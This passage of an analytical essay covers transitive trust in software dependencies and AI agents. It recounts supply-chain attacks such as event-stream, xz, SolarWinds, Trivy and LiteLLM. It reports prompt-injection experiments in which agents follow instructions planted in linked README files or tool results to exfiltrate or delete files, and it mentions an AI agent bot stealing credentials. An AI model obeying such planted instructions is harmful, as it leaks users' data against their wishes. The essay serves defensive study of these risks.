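# Transitive trust in what AI agents retrieve, and its parallels with software dependency attacks

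## How trust passes along a chain of references

Transitive trust is trust in one thing that extends, without a separate decision, to whatever that thing refers to or relies on. Writers on computer security have used the term since at least the 1990s, and ordinary software is the plainest example. Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. They build on packages, which are pieces of code that other people have published for reuse. A package that a program needs is called a dependency. Packages have dependencies too, so a developer who installs one package also gets the packages it needs, the packages those need, and so on. Strangers, rather than the developer, chose these additional packages, which are called transitive dependencies.

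AI agents extend transitive trust to plain text. An agent is a language model that reads material and uses tools to do things such as run commands or open web pages. An agent given one trusted file will often open the pages that the file links to and install what those pages recommend, without asking the user about either.

*Transitive Trust*, an undated Columbia University lecture slide, states that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C. It warns that A often doesn't know this.

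### Whether trust is transitive at all

Christianson and Harbison (1997) rejected the rule in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, a paper they gave at a security workshop in 1996. They objected to any account of trust that lets B add to A's trust assumptions without A's explicit consent, or even her awareness, because B could then add to A's risks at any time and A could not limit them. They argued that nobody has to accept this, and that people who think they have proved trust transitive have usually confused it with something else.

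People who call trust transitive are usually describing reliance. Harbison (1997), in *Trusting in Computer Systems*, pointed out that reliance is transitive. If A relies on B for something and B relies on C for it, then A relies on C, whether or not A agrees or has heard of C. Harbison saw trust as a stance that a person takes in place of knowledge they lack, and that nobody can take on someone else's behalf. He was objecting to Cheswick and Bellovin's 1994 book on firewalls, which used "transitive trust" for networked computers that extend their trust to further machines without the others' knowledge. Harbison thought the right word was reliance, or perhaps delegation.

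He was probably right about the word, but the usage has survived, and it does name something real, which is A's exposure to C. The objection still matters because A may be exposed to C without having any reason to think well of C.

*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) shows where a supposed justification for transitive trust fails. Alice trusts Bob about a statement if she believes it whenever she believes Bob has asserted it. Suppose Alice trusts Bob, Bob trusts Carol, and Alice hears Carol assert something. The flawed argument is that Bob would believe the assertion if he knew Carol had made it. Alice thinks Bob is competent, so she accepts whatever he would believe, and therefore she should believe Carol.

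The gap is in the first step, because Alice knows what Carol said to her but not what Carol would say to Bob, or how Bob would interpret the same words. In Christianson's counterexample, adapted from the 1996 paper, Carol holds the backup copy of Bob's cryptographic key and asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain number. Alice believes that the number is the key, but Bob knows the message means that Carol has destroyed the backup. Alice ends up with a false belief even though Bob was right to trust Carol and never told Alice anything false.

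Christianson also gives a more everyday example. Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol has always serviced his car superbly. But Carol fancies Bob, and Alice gets worse service. Bob was again honest, but his experience wasn't evidence of how Carol would treat Alice. Links on the web have the same weakness, because the person who links to a page has seen only what the server sent them that day, and it may send a later reader something different.

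### Trusting a source and trusting its choices

"A trusts B" can mean that A believes what B says, or that A believes B chooses other sources well. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, calls the first functional trust and the second referral trust. Functional trust is trust that someone can do a job, such as repairing a car, while referral trust is trust that someone can recommend a person to do it. People often deserve one without the other, as when an excellent cook doesn't know which restaurants are good.

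Jøsang held that trust is transitive under certain conditions. In a valid chain, the last step is functional trust and every step before it is referral trust. What Alice trusts the last person to do must also fall within the scope of what she trusts each earlier person to advise on. In one of his examples, Bob is Alice's babysitter and Eric is Bob's mechanic, but it doesn't follow that Alice trusts Eric to look after her child or fix her car. Even a valid chain gives Alice no more confidence in the last person than the last recommender has.

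His account also assumes that Bob tells Alice he trusts Eric. A hyperlink or a line in a list of dependencies is a much weaker signal, because its author may have examined the target for a week or may have pasted the top search result. Software that follows the reference treats both cases alike.

### Agents, harnesses and skills

An agent works inside a harness, the software around the model that runs its tools and determines what needs approval. Users can loosen the approval requirements. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who puts a shell command under an "always allow" rule, so the agent can run it with no further prompt when a later instruction calls for it.

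Many of those instructions now come from skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent loads for a task, with a main file called SKILL.md. According to *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, Anthropic's description of the format, the agent starts with only the name and description of each installed skill. If a skill looks relevant to the task, the agent reads all of SKILL.md, then opens the other files only when it needs them.

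This arrangement saves space, since a model can hold only so much text at a time. Microsoft's documentation puts a skill's name and description at about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and recommends fewer than 5,000 for the body of SKILL.md, with detailed reference material in separate files. Skill authors who follow that advice move much of their content out of the file a person is most likely to open.

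Agents also draw on MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools, and text describing them, through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. These servers can also supply data and ready-made prompts. In *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, an August 2026 guide to add-ons for Anthropic's coding agent, Red Hat points out that whoever runs a server can change what it returns without changing any file in the add-on. Reviewing those files therefore won't catch the change.

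This matters for security because of indirect prompt injection, in which someone with no right to instruct an agent places instructions in material it will read. *SOK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents at run time, describes the mechanism. The agent's own tool fetches a page or an email and puts the contents in the model's context with the user's request. The model receives both as text. An attacker has to get code into a dependency to reach an ordinary program through it, whereas a sentence may be enough to redirect an agent.

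### A chain of five items

Suppose a user wants charts made from sales figures and installs a skill to make them. The user reads SKILL.md, finds it sensible and approves it. SKILL.md points to a reference file in the same folder. The reference file links to a charting vendor's documentation page, the page names a package to install, and the package has a dependency. Link depth is the number of references followed from the starting file, which has depth 0.

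| Item | Link depth | Who controls it | When the agent gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. SKILL.md | 0 | The skill's author | At installation, with the user's approval |
| 2. Bundled reference file | 1 | The skill's author | At installation, in the same folder |
| 3. Vendor's documentation page | 2 | The vendor | During the task |
| 4. Package | 3 | The package's maintainers | During the task |
| 5. The package's dependency | 4 | Other maintainers | During the task, along with the package |

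The user approved only item 1. Under Jøsang's rule, that approval justifies running item 5 only if the user has referral trust in the skill author's choice of vendor, the vendor's choice of package and the package maintainers' choice of dependency, and functional trust in the dependency itself. At best the user has formed a view of the skill's author, and that view is probably about how well the author explains charts rather than how carefully the author picks vendors.

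The scope of trust also widens along this chain, whereas Jøsang's condition only lets it stay the same or narrow. The user trusted a skill to draw charts, but a package can do far more than that. In *Small World with High Risks*, a study of the JavaScript package registry npm, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) noted that every package in an installation, however deep, could run its own setup scripts with the user's full operating-system permissions. JavaScript could not give one package fewer privileges than another. So item 5, which the user has never heard of, may be able to read any file the user can read, before the agent has drawn anything.

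Real chains take other forms. In Red Hat's example, a skill invokes a command, the command calls a script, and the script contacts an MCP server, though the user consented only to an installation. Yang and colleagues describe an AI travel agent that searches the web for hotels near a conference in Berlin, finds a blog post about a corporate discount, and downloads a code library that the post recommends. Nobody knew of the blog post or the library when the agent went into service.

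Yang and colleagues see this as the great difference from traditional software, where they say dependencies resolve to known files before the program runs. That slightly oversimplifies traditional software. As Zimmermann and colleagues explain, npm developers can declare a range of acceptable versions, so the same package installed on two different days may bring in different code. A lockfile, which lists every component with its exact version, prevents this for developers who keep one. A firmer difference is that a package manager can work out the full list of packages before installing them, whereas in the charting example no one can list items 4 and 5 until the agent has opened the vendor's page.

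### How long the chains get

Zimmermann and colleagues used npm's published metadata up to April 2018 to build a graph of 676,539 software packages, with an arrow from each package to every package it directly needed. Following the arrows from any package leads to all the other packages a user implicitly trusts by installing it. The implicitly trusted maintainers are the people who can publish at least one of those packages.

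Installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Few of these packages were direct dependencies, which averaged only 2.8 per package in 2018. That was up from 1.3 in 2011, but the number of indirect dependencies had grown much faster. The 10,000 most popular packages relied on fewer maintainers, about 20 on average, though 643 of them each relied on more than a hundred.

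These figures are old now. *I Know What You Imported Last Summer* (2021) counted maintainers the same way for PyPI, the Python package registry, and found an average of 49 for its top 10,000 packages as of 2019. That is more than double npm's figure for popular packages a year earlier. Practices differ between the registries, so the two numbers don't show a trend, but long chains were clearly not unique to JavaScript.

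Small risks add up over chains of this length. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the 79 packages has an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised. The probability that all 79 are sound is then 0.999⁷⁹, or about 92.4%, which leaves a 7.6% chance that at least one is compromised. A developer who considered only three direct dependencies would have estimated 0.3%. On these numbers, the Columbia slide's maxim that a web of trust is as secure as its weakest link understates the risk, because the whole chain is less likely to be sound than any single package in it.

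The 79 packages share 39 maintainers, so the independence assumption does not hold. An attacker who steals one maintainer's account, as happened with the npm package eslint-scope in 2018, can poison everything that maintainer publishes. If the 0.1% applies to each account instead of each package, a single user's chance of trouble falls, perhaps unexpectedly, to about 3.8%.

When many packages share maintainers, a single compromise can harm more users. Zimmermann and colleagues found that 391 maintainers could each affect more than 10,000 packages, and that 20 maintainers together could reach more than half of npm. Failures through shared maintainers would leave most days without incident but occasionally harm a very large number of users at once, whereas independent failures would harm a few users every day. This concentration also helps defenders somewhat, because the study estimated that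 vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the risk from compromised accounts.

The risk is also unlikely to be uniform. Attackers choose their targets, and a package that 100,000 others depend on, directly or indirectly, is worth far more effort than one with no dependents. A typical installation includes these heavily used packages, so an average over the whole registry would understate the danger to a typical user.

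The links in an agent's chain depend on each other even more directly, because each item determines the next. In the charting example, whoever controls the vendor's page can change which package is listed there, and the package's maintainers choose its dependencies. An attacker who takes over item 3 can therefore supply items 4 and 5 instead of having to compromise them.

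## How software attacks have used inherited trust

In 1984, Ken Thompson used his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, to describe an attack that nobody could find by reading source code. The attack works through the compiler, which translates the source code people write into the binary code a computer runs. Everyone who compiles a program relies on the compiler, but hardly anyone inspects it.

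An attacker could alter a C compiler so that it recognizes the source code of Unix's login program and adds a secret password while compiling it. Anyone who reads the login program's source will find nothing wrong, but the alteration is still visible in the compiler's source. The attacker can hide that too, because the compiler is also a C program, and programmers compile each new version with the previous one. A second alteration makes the compiler recognize its own source and put both alterations into the new copy. The attacker compiles this version once, installs the result, and deletes both alterations from the source. Every later compiler still contains them, although they no longer appear in the source of either program.

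Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from tools they did not build themselves, and suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more. An expert could detect his attack by examining the compiler's binary, and David A. Wheeler showed in the 2000s that compiling the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the results can also expose it. But someone worried about the login program would first have to suspect a compiler that an earlier compiler had corrupted.

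### Where attackers can get in

Most real attackers have found easier routes. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) lists 107 distinct ways to get malicious code into open-source software that other people will download and run. It draws on 183 scientific works and many blog posts and incident reports, and supports the list with 94 real attacks or vulnerabilities. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Ladisa and Ponta, 2023) extended the list to 117.

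The taxonomy is an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and alternative ways of reaching it below. It has three main branches. In the first, an attacker publishes a new malicious package and persuades people to use it. In the second, the attacker publishes a package whose name people will confuse with that of a legitimate one. In the third, the attacker compromises a package that people already use by altering its source code, interfering with the build (the step that turns source code into the files users install) or tampering with its distribution.

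This third branch is by far the largest, because an existing package depends on so many people and systems. It also refers back to the root of the tree, because an attacker can take over a maintainer's computer through a malicious open-source component that the maintainer has installed. A successful attack on one package can therefore be the first step in an attack on another.

Ladisa and colleagues also surveyed 134 software developers. About 90% knew that attackers publish new malicious packages, but only 64% knew that attackers tamper with builds. For every type of attack except new malicious packages, most respondents didn't know whether they had any protection.

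### One more dependency

In 2018 event-stream, an npm package for handling streams of data, had around two million downloads a week. Its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it. When a stranger with the username right9ctrl offered to take over the work, Tarr gave them the right to publish new versions. On September 9 the new maintainer released a version that required another package, flatmap-stream, which was harmless at the time. A malicious version of flatmap-stream came out on October 5. Because event-stream accepted any compatible version of flatmap-stream, new installations began to include the malicious one.

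The malicious code did nothing on most computers because its author had encrypted it, and the key was the description of one program, a bitcoin wallet called Copay. The code could run only as part of Copay, where it tried to steal the private keys of users with large balances.

Tarr's users trusted event-stream, and a one-line change to its list of dependencies endangered them. Anyone could have seen that change, or compared the npm copy of flatmap-stream with its public repository on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, and found that the repository lacked the malicious part. It took more than six weeks for someone to do so. The attacker had happened to use an outdated encryption function, which caused newer versions of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, to print a warning. Ayrton Sparling, one of the developers puzzled by the warning, traced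 it to flatmap-stream and reported it on November 20.

An attacker used the same method against axios, a far more popular package, on March 31, 2026. Programmers use axios to request data over the web, and Veracode's *Breaking Down the Axios Supply Chain Attack* puts its downloads at more than 100 million a week. Veracode compared one of the two malicious versions with the release before it and found that only one file differed, where the attacker had added a line requiring a package called plain-crypto-js. All 85 of axios's own source files were unchanged, so a reviewer who read them all would have found nothing malicious.

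The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reports in *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026) that the new dependency downloaded further malicious programs from the attacker's servers. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) identifies the malware as a trojan that gave the attacker remote access to the computer. Datadog counted 174,000 npm packages that depend on axios, so many victims may never have chosen to install axios themselves.

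Tarr gave the event-stream attacker the right to publish, but the axios attacker had to steal it. Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack [v1.14.1] [0.30.4]* quoted the maintainer's own account of the deception, which used impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting to gain access to the lead maintainer's computer.

npm removed the malicious axios versions after about three hours. Better monitoring probably explains part of the difference from event-stream, but the attacks also differed in how visible they were. The event-stream code stayed inactive for almost everyone who installed it, while the axios trojan ran on every computer that installed the new dependency.

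### The wrong package under a familiar name

Attackers can leave a legitimate package untouched and trick people into installing a different one. The simplest way is to register a likely misspelling of the package's name. Ladisa and colleagues note that this takes relatively little effort, since the attacker needs no access to the real project. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) found a package called tdqm, which swaps two letters in the name of the popular Python package tqdm, in more than 960 public lists of dependencies, giving whoever controlled the misspelled name an opportunity to attack.

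Dependency confusion works even when developers spell the package name correctly. Many companies keep private packages on their own servers and refer to them by name, as they do public ones. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan described how he had found some of these private names in code that companies had accidentally made public. He registered the same names on the public registries npm, PyPI and RubyGems, and gave his packages very high version numbers. Many companies' tools checked both the private server and the public registry and installed the highest version they found, which was Birsan's.

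Birsan's packages did little more than report where they had run. They reached more than 35 organizations, including Apple and Microsoft. The companies learned of the problem from Birsan, and several paid him rewards for finding it. Nothing in their code or lists of dependencies had changed. The companies trusted each package's name and relied on a tool to select its source. A company could have noticed the problem by checking which server each package came from, but the operators of the public registries had no way to know that a name already belonged to someone's private package.

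In December 2022, an attacker used the same method against users of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. PyTorch's experimental builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own server. The attacker registered a package with the same name on PyPI, and people who followed the standard instructions got that one instead. Bagmar and Saraf report that it stole login keys and other settings from their computers.

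### Clean source, malicious product

The attack on SolarWinds most resembled Thompson's compiler attack. SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that large organizations use to monitor their networks. Attackers got into the company's systems in 2019, and in February 2020 they installed malware on the server that built Orion. When a build started, the malware replaced one source file with a backdoored version, then restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the finished update with its own certificate, so its customers' computers accepted the update as genuine.

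Ladisa and colleagues report that about 18,000 customers downloaded the infected software. The attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, exploited only a small fraction of them. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies in that group.

Customers trusted SolarWinds' signature, which correctly identified the company but could not show what had happened on its build server. SolarWinds' own programmers would have found no sign of the change in their repository. The company might have caught it by rebuilding Orion on a separate, clean machine and comparing the results. FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, discovered the attack in late 2020. Its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone for approving logins to an employee's account, and they traced the intrusion back to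 Orion.

According to Ladisa and colleagues, tampering with a build affects fewer people than tampering with source code, because anyone who compiles the program themselves escapes the attack. The malicious code is usually harder to find, though, especially in compiled languages. Customers couldn't have compiled Orion themselves, because SolarWinds didn't publish its source. Where the source is public, users can do their own builds, but the 17 security experts whom Ladisa and colleagues consulted gave this the worst ratio of usefulness to cost among 33 safeguards. One pointed out that it helps only if someone reviews the code.

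### Files that nobody reads

The xz attack of 2024 depended on files that reviewers had good reasons to ignore. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had for years maintained xz, a compression tool that comes with nearly every Linux system. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes, while other accounts, probably belonging to the same people, pressed Collin to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February and March 2024 released two versions containing a backdoor.

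Most of the backdoor was stored in two compressed files in the project's test data. A compression tool needs samples of valid and damaged input for its tests, so the files looked ordinary, and anyone who opened them would have seen only meaningless bytes. They were secondary files, meaning files other than the main one that a person or scanner opens first, and they did nothing on their own.

A build script contained the instructions for extracting the backdoor and adding it to xz. Jia Tan put the altered script in the release archive, the packaged copy from which many Linux distributions build the software, but left it out of the public repository. Even a careful reviewer of the repository would therefore have read slightly different code from what the distributions compiled. Someone who noticed an extra file in the archive might not have been suspicious, because release archives for this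 kind of project routinely contain generated files that the repository lacks.

The apparent target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to computers remotely. OpenSSH itself doesn't need xz, but several Linux distributions had modified it to work with systemd, the software that starts and manages other programs, and systemd's library loaded the xz library. Anyone who ran OpenSSH on those distributions therefore relied on Jia Tan, although the OpenSSH developers had never decided to.

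Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins on a test system were taking about half a second longer than they should have. He published his findings on March 29, 2024, before the new versions had reached most stable Linux releases. The event-stream attacker had also hidden encrypted code in a file of test data, but Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the right to add files to the project.

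### Labels that point to different code

Many projects build and test their code on GitHub Actions, an automated service that runs a series of steps whenever the code changes. Developers borrow many of these steps, called actions, from other people. They usually identify an action by its name and a version tag, a label attached to one snapshot, or commit, of the code. Anyone with sufficient rights to the action's repository can move the tag to another commit.

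On March 14, 2025, an attacker redirected most of the version tags of tj-actions/changed-files, including old ones, to malicious code. More than 23,000 repositories used this GitHub Action. When a project using one of those tags next ran its build, the code copied passwords and access tokens from the machine's memory into the build log, which anyone could read if the project was public.

The affected developers had changed nothing. Some may have examined the version they were using months earlier, but the tag they had recorded now pointed to a different commit. They could have noticed by comparing the two commits, but few people do this for a version they have already accepted. The security company StepSecurity discovered the attack when its monitoring showed builds contacting an unexpected address. Investigators later traced the attack back through another action, which tj-actions relied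 on, to an access token that the attackers had stolen months before from a maintainer of a third project.

BoostSecurity Labs' *20 Days Later* points out that the same thing happened again almost exactly a year later. The target was Trivy, a tool that scans software for known security flaws. Trivy is particularly useful for an attacker to control because developers run it inside builds that hold their credentials. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, gives its account in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026).

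The attack began in late February 2026 (February 28, according to StepSecurity), when a bot stole a powerful access token from Trivy's build system. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, describes the bot as an AI agent working from instructions in ordinary language. Aqua disclosed the incident on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, so the attackers kept their access.

On March 19 the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags on Trivy's main GitHub action, according to Aqua's timeline, and all seven tags on a related action. They also released a malicious version of Trivy itself. To disguise each moved tag, they copied the author, dates and message of the original commit onto the forged one. The malicious code stole credentials and then ran the normal scan, so developers saw the results they expected.

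The disguise had flaws. GitHub had signed the original commits, but the forgeries were unsigned. Some were dated 2021 or 2022 but directly followed a commit made in March 2026. Anyone who inspected the history could have seen these signs, but an automated build just fetches whatever the tag points to. The Trivy team noticed the attack about three hours after it began, but by Aqua's figures, users of the main action remained exposed for almost 12 hours. The attackers still had access on March 22, when they published two more malicious releases.

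Aqua found no sign that its commercial products had used the malicious code. They run on a separate copy of Trivy that takes in open-source changes only after a delay and a security review.

### From one publisher to the next

Attackers used the credentials they stole through Trivy to reach other packages. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy to npm packages and then to another security scanner, Checkmarx KICS. The campaign reached LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs use AI models from many companies, on March 24 and the Python package telnyx three days later.

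Attackers bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process and uploaded two malicious versions straight to PyPI, while the public repository remained clean. In LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the developers say they believe the attack started with Trivy, which they ran as a security check in their build process. Users who trusted LiteLLM also depended on Trivy, without having chosen to, because the project had trusted Trivy with access to its secrets.

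FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that the malicious version of LiteLLM had no matching release on GitHub. FutureSearch, an AI research company, was the first to report the attack to PyPI, but it was alerted by a crash on an engineer's machine, not by the missing release. An MCP plug-in in the engineer's code editor had installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. The malicious version included a file that ran whenever Python started, and because that file itself started Python, the copies multiplied until the machine crashed. Without this mistake by the attackers, the engineer might have noticed nothing.

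The two official accounts disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI ran the quarantine and recorded the first report as arriving 79 minutes after the upload.

The malicious versions received more than 119,000 downloads in those 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute, which would be roughly 258,000 in the same time. The malicious downloads were about 46% of that, in line with PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version available. The rest presumably requested an older one. Automated systems often install the same package repeatedly, so the number of people affected was probably much smaller than 119,000,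 but many installations still happened despite the fast response.

Attackers had already automated the step from one publisher to the next. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud, malware that spreads by itself, began moving through npm. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials and sent them to the attacker. If it found a token for publishing on npm, it released infected versions of the developer's own packages, which spread the worm to their users. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reports that the worm compromised more than 500 packages.

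Each infected release looked to users like a routine update from a maintainer they already trusted. The maintainers were better placed to notice, because versions they hadn't published were appearing under their names. Developers and security companies raised the alarm on September 15 after seeing suspicious releases of several packages, including one with about two million weekly downloads.

A descendant of Shai-Hulud spread much faster on August 4, 2026. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reports that it infected 2,212 versions of 444 packages in under four hours. The first 11 packages belonged to projects run by one developer, Jared Wray. They included keyv, a storage library with more than 150 million weekly downloads. The worm then spread to 433 others, many of which companies use to build their own applications.

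The attacker had taken over Wray's GitHub account, so they didn't need an npm token. At 09:02 UTC someone using the account added malicious files to keyv's repository, along with a test that made them look intentional, and deleted the test 21 minutes later. A new release then triggered the project's own automated workflow, which built the package and published it to npm at 09:35. The package had a valid provenance attestation, a signed statement of its source and how it was built. The attestation was accurate, but the source it identified already contained the malware.

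As with axios, the attacker left the library's working code unchanged but added two files and an instruction to run one of them during installation. A comparison with the previous version would have shown this immediately. Someone posted a public warning 43 minutes after the release, but the worm had already been spreading for more than half an hour. The worm also left settings files in keyv's repository that would run the malware if a developer opened the project in certain editors or AI coding tools, even without installing anything.

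Two days later, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reported more than 1,300 infected versions and two billion monthly downloads. The download figure covers all versions of the packages, and most of those downloads would have been of clean versions. It also counts a single installation several times when that installation includes several of the packages.

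Attackers used stolen accounts repeatedly in 2026. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the June 1 compromise of at least 32 Red Hat packages to one employee's GitHub account.

Attackers can sometimes exploit inherited trust without stealing credentials. npm's trusted publishing lets a project name a GitHub repository whose workflow may publish its packages, so the project doesn't need a long-lived token that could be stolen. In October 2026, Zorz (2026) reported a flaw in this system in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*. Anyone who claimed an abandoned repository name could have published new versions of more than 1,500 packages. GitHub says it has fixed the flaw. Ladisa and colleagues had listed the underlying problem in 2022 as "dangling references", names or addresses that outlive the projects they belonged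 to.

### Six patterns

The event-stream, xz and LiteLLM attacks were discovered because the malicious code had unintended side effects, and FireEye discovered the SolarWinds attack while investigating a break-in at its own company. Other attacks have probably gone undetected, so the known cases likely overrepresent careless attackers.

Ladisa and colleagues give each method of attack one place in their tree, but an actual attack often exploits several unchecked links. The axios attacker, for example, stole the right to publish and used it to add a dependency. Six patterns recur:

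- An added dependency: a package that people already trust begins to require another that they have never examined, as in event-stream and axios.
- A confused name or source: someone asks for one package and gets another, because the names are similar or the tool looks in the wrong place. Birsan's experiment and torchtriton are examples.
- A compromised builder: the source code is clean, but the system that turns it into a finished program adds something malicious. Thompson described this, and it happened to SolarWinds.
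- An unread secondary file: the harmful material is in test data, a build script or some other file that reviewers tend to skip, as in xz.
- A version that moves after review: a label stays the same while someone changes the code it points to, as with tj-actions and Trivy.
- A stolen publishing right: an attacker releases malware through a real maintainer's account, token or workflow, as in LiteLLM and both npm worms.

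## How agents treat instructions they reach through a link

Unlike a package manager, which installs whatever a list of dependencies names, an agent can read an item before acting on it, so it could refuse to follow a chain further if something looked odd. If agents did this reliably, later links would be less dangerous for them than for ordinary software. In experiments so far, agents have caught some attacks almost every time and missed others almost every time, and the number of links between the user and the attack explains little of the difference.

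### What happens when an agent follows a link

When the model requests a page, the harness fetches it and adds its text to the context, which is everything the model works from. The model then chooses its next step, such as opening a link on that page. Fetched text stays in the context unless the harness removes it, so it can influence every later step of the task.

Harnesses usually label text that an agent reaches through a link as tool output, and the request that fetched the page normally includes its address. The model gets little other information about where the text came from. The label doesn't show that the user chose the first page in a chain of links and a stranger chose the third, because both arrive as tool output. The label also doesn't force the model to do anything. An operating system can block a program from opening a file, but a model has to learn during training to give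 less weight to instructions in tool output, and it may not always do so.

An agent can also follow a reference without reading what it points to. It may run a script that a project's documentation mentions, or pass a list of packages straight to an installer. The contents never enter the model's context, so the model cannot judge them.

### Instructions at link depths 0 to 5

Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, tested the effect of link depth, the number of links an agent must follow to reach an instruction. They collected 500 README files, which explain how to install and use a project, from public GitHub repositories, 100 for each of five programming languages. They added an instruction to send a private file off the computer, worded as a routine setup step. In some versions the instruction was in the README itself (depth 0), and in others it was one to five links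 away.

The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a 2025 model, and could use the computer's files, command line and network connection. Kao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached an outside server. They also tested particular actions at each depth, running each combination seven times. For uploading the file, the success rates at depths 0 to 5 were 0.857, 1, 1, 0.714, 0.428 and 0.428. The table gives these and three other results as successful runs out of seven.

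| Action | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the file through an application | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy the file to a server with a command | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Delete a file with a command | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Email the file | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Three further actions, such as sharing the uploaded file, appear to be follow-up steps in the same attacks, so they add little independent evidence.

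Seven runs per depth are too few to compare neighboring depths. Uploads succeeded in only one more run at depth 1 than at depth 0. Even the drop from 7 of 7 at depth 2 to 3 of 7 at depth 4 is small enough that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about 7% of the time. The evidence for a decline looks stronger if we combine depths, since uploads succeeded in all 14 runs at depths 1 and 2 but in only 6 of 14 at depths 4 and 5.

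Kao and colleagues also ran a larger test of link depth, averaging results from three random samples of 200 README files each. They report that attacks succeeded more often at shallow link depths than in the README itself, and that success gradually declined beyond two links. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* gives success rates of about 91% at two links and, in a separate test of wording, about 84% for direct commands. If the 84% refers to commands in the README itself, which neither source makes clear, two links added about seven percentage points, more than chance would readily produce in samples of this size. However, the paper's abstract gives 85% as the highest success rate, which is hard to reconcile with 91%.

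Putting instructions one or two links away probably didn't make this agent more careful, and may have made it slightly less careful. The more important result may be that it also obeyed most of the instructions in the README itself (depth 0), and moving them to a different part of the file made little difference.

### Caution or never arriving

Kao and colleagues interpret the decline beyond two links as growing caution, and they therefore suggest letting agents follow only one documentation link. But an attack at depth 5 can also fail because the agent never opens the fifth page.

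At depth 4, at least, the results for commands count against the explanation that uploads fell to 3 of 7 runs because the agent had stopped following links. The agent copied a file to a server in 6 of 7 runs at that depth and deleted one in all 7, so it was usually reaching the instruction. The difference between commands and uploads must mostly have arisen after that point.

That still doesn't show caution. An upload takes several steps in an application, while a command takes one, and an agent that has read four extra pages may be more likely to fail at the longer task. Kao and colleagues themselves suggest that uploads succeed slightly less often than commands overall because they are harder, not because of any safety check. They recorded explicit refusals at each depth, and a matching rise in refusals would support caution as the explanation. But they cite only the falling success rate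 as evidence of caution, and an attack also counted as a failure if the agent ignored the instruction or sent the wrong file.

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tried to separate attacks that an agent resisted from attacks it never encountered. Each of 20 office tasks, such as checking a calendar or summarizing a report, came with a sequence of three tools. Rashidi put a malicious instruction in the result of one tool call, from the first to the fifth. This resembles link depth in that the agent may stop before it reaches the instruction, although one result didn't necessarily point to the next.

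With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate was 60% when the instruction was at the first tool call, 20% at the second, 10% at the third and zero after that. Most of the decline occurred because agents finished before reaching the instruction. For example, an agent that could answer the user from the calendar alone never opened the contact list, which contained the instruction. At the second and third positions, 13 of the 20 runs ended too early. No task needed a fourth or fifth tool, so hardly any runs reached those positions.

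In Rashidi's data, the model resisted a larger share of attacks at later positions. Among runs that got far enough, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 at the first tool call, 4 of 7 at the second, 2 of 7 at the third and none of 5 beyond that. Rashidi concludes that resistance did not change with position, because the number of runs that resisted showed no trend (6, 3, 5, 4 and 1). But far fewer runs reached the later positions, so shares are more informative than counts. Both measures come from very few runs, and Rashidi inferred that an agent had met the instruction from the number of tool calls it made, so some runs counted as resisting may never have opened the altered result.

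Early finishing therefore probably explains most of the fall in this experiment. It protects agents only by chance, and a user can remove that protection by asking for something that requires every step. The same attacks never worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from late 2025. When the instruction was in the first result, Haiku called no tools in 9 of 20 runs and didn't follow the instruction in the other 11.

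### Longer routes in web browsing

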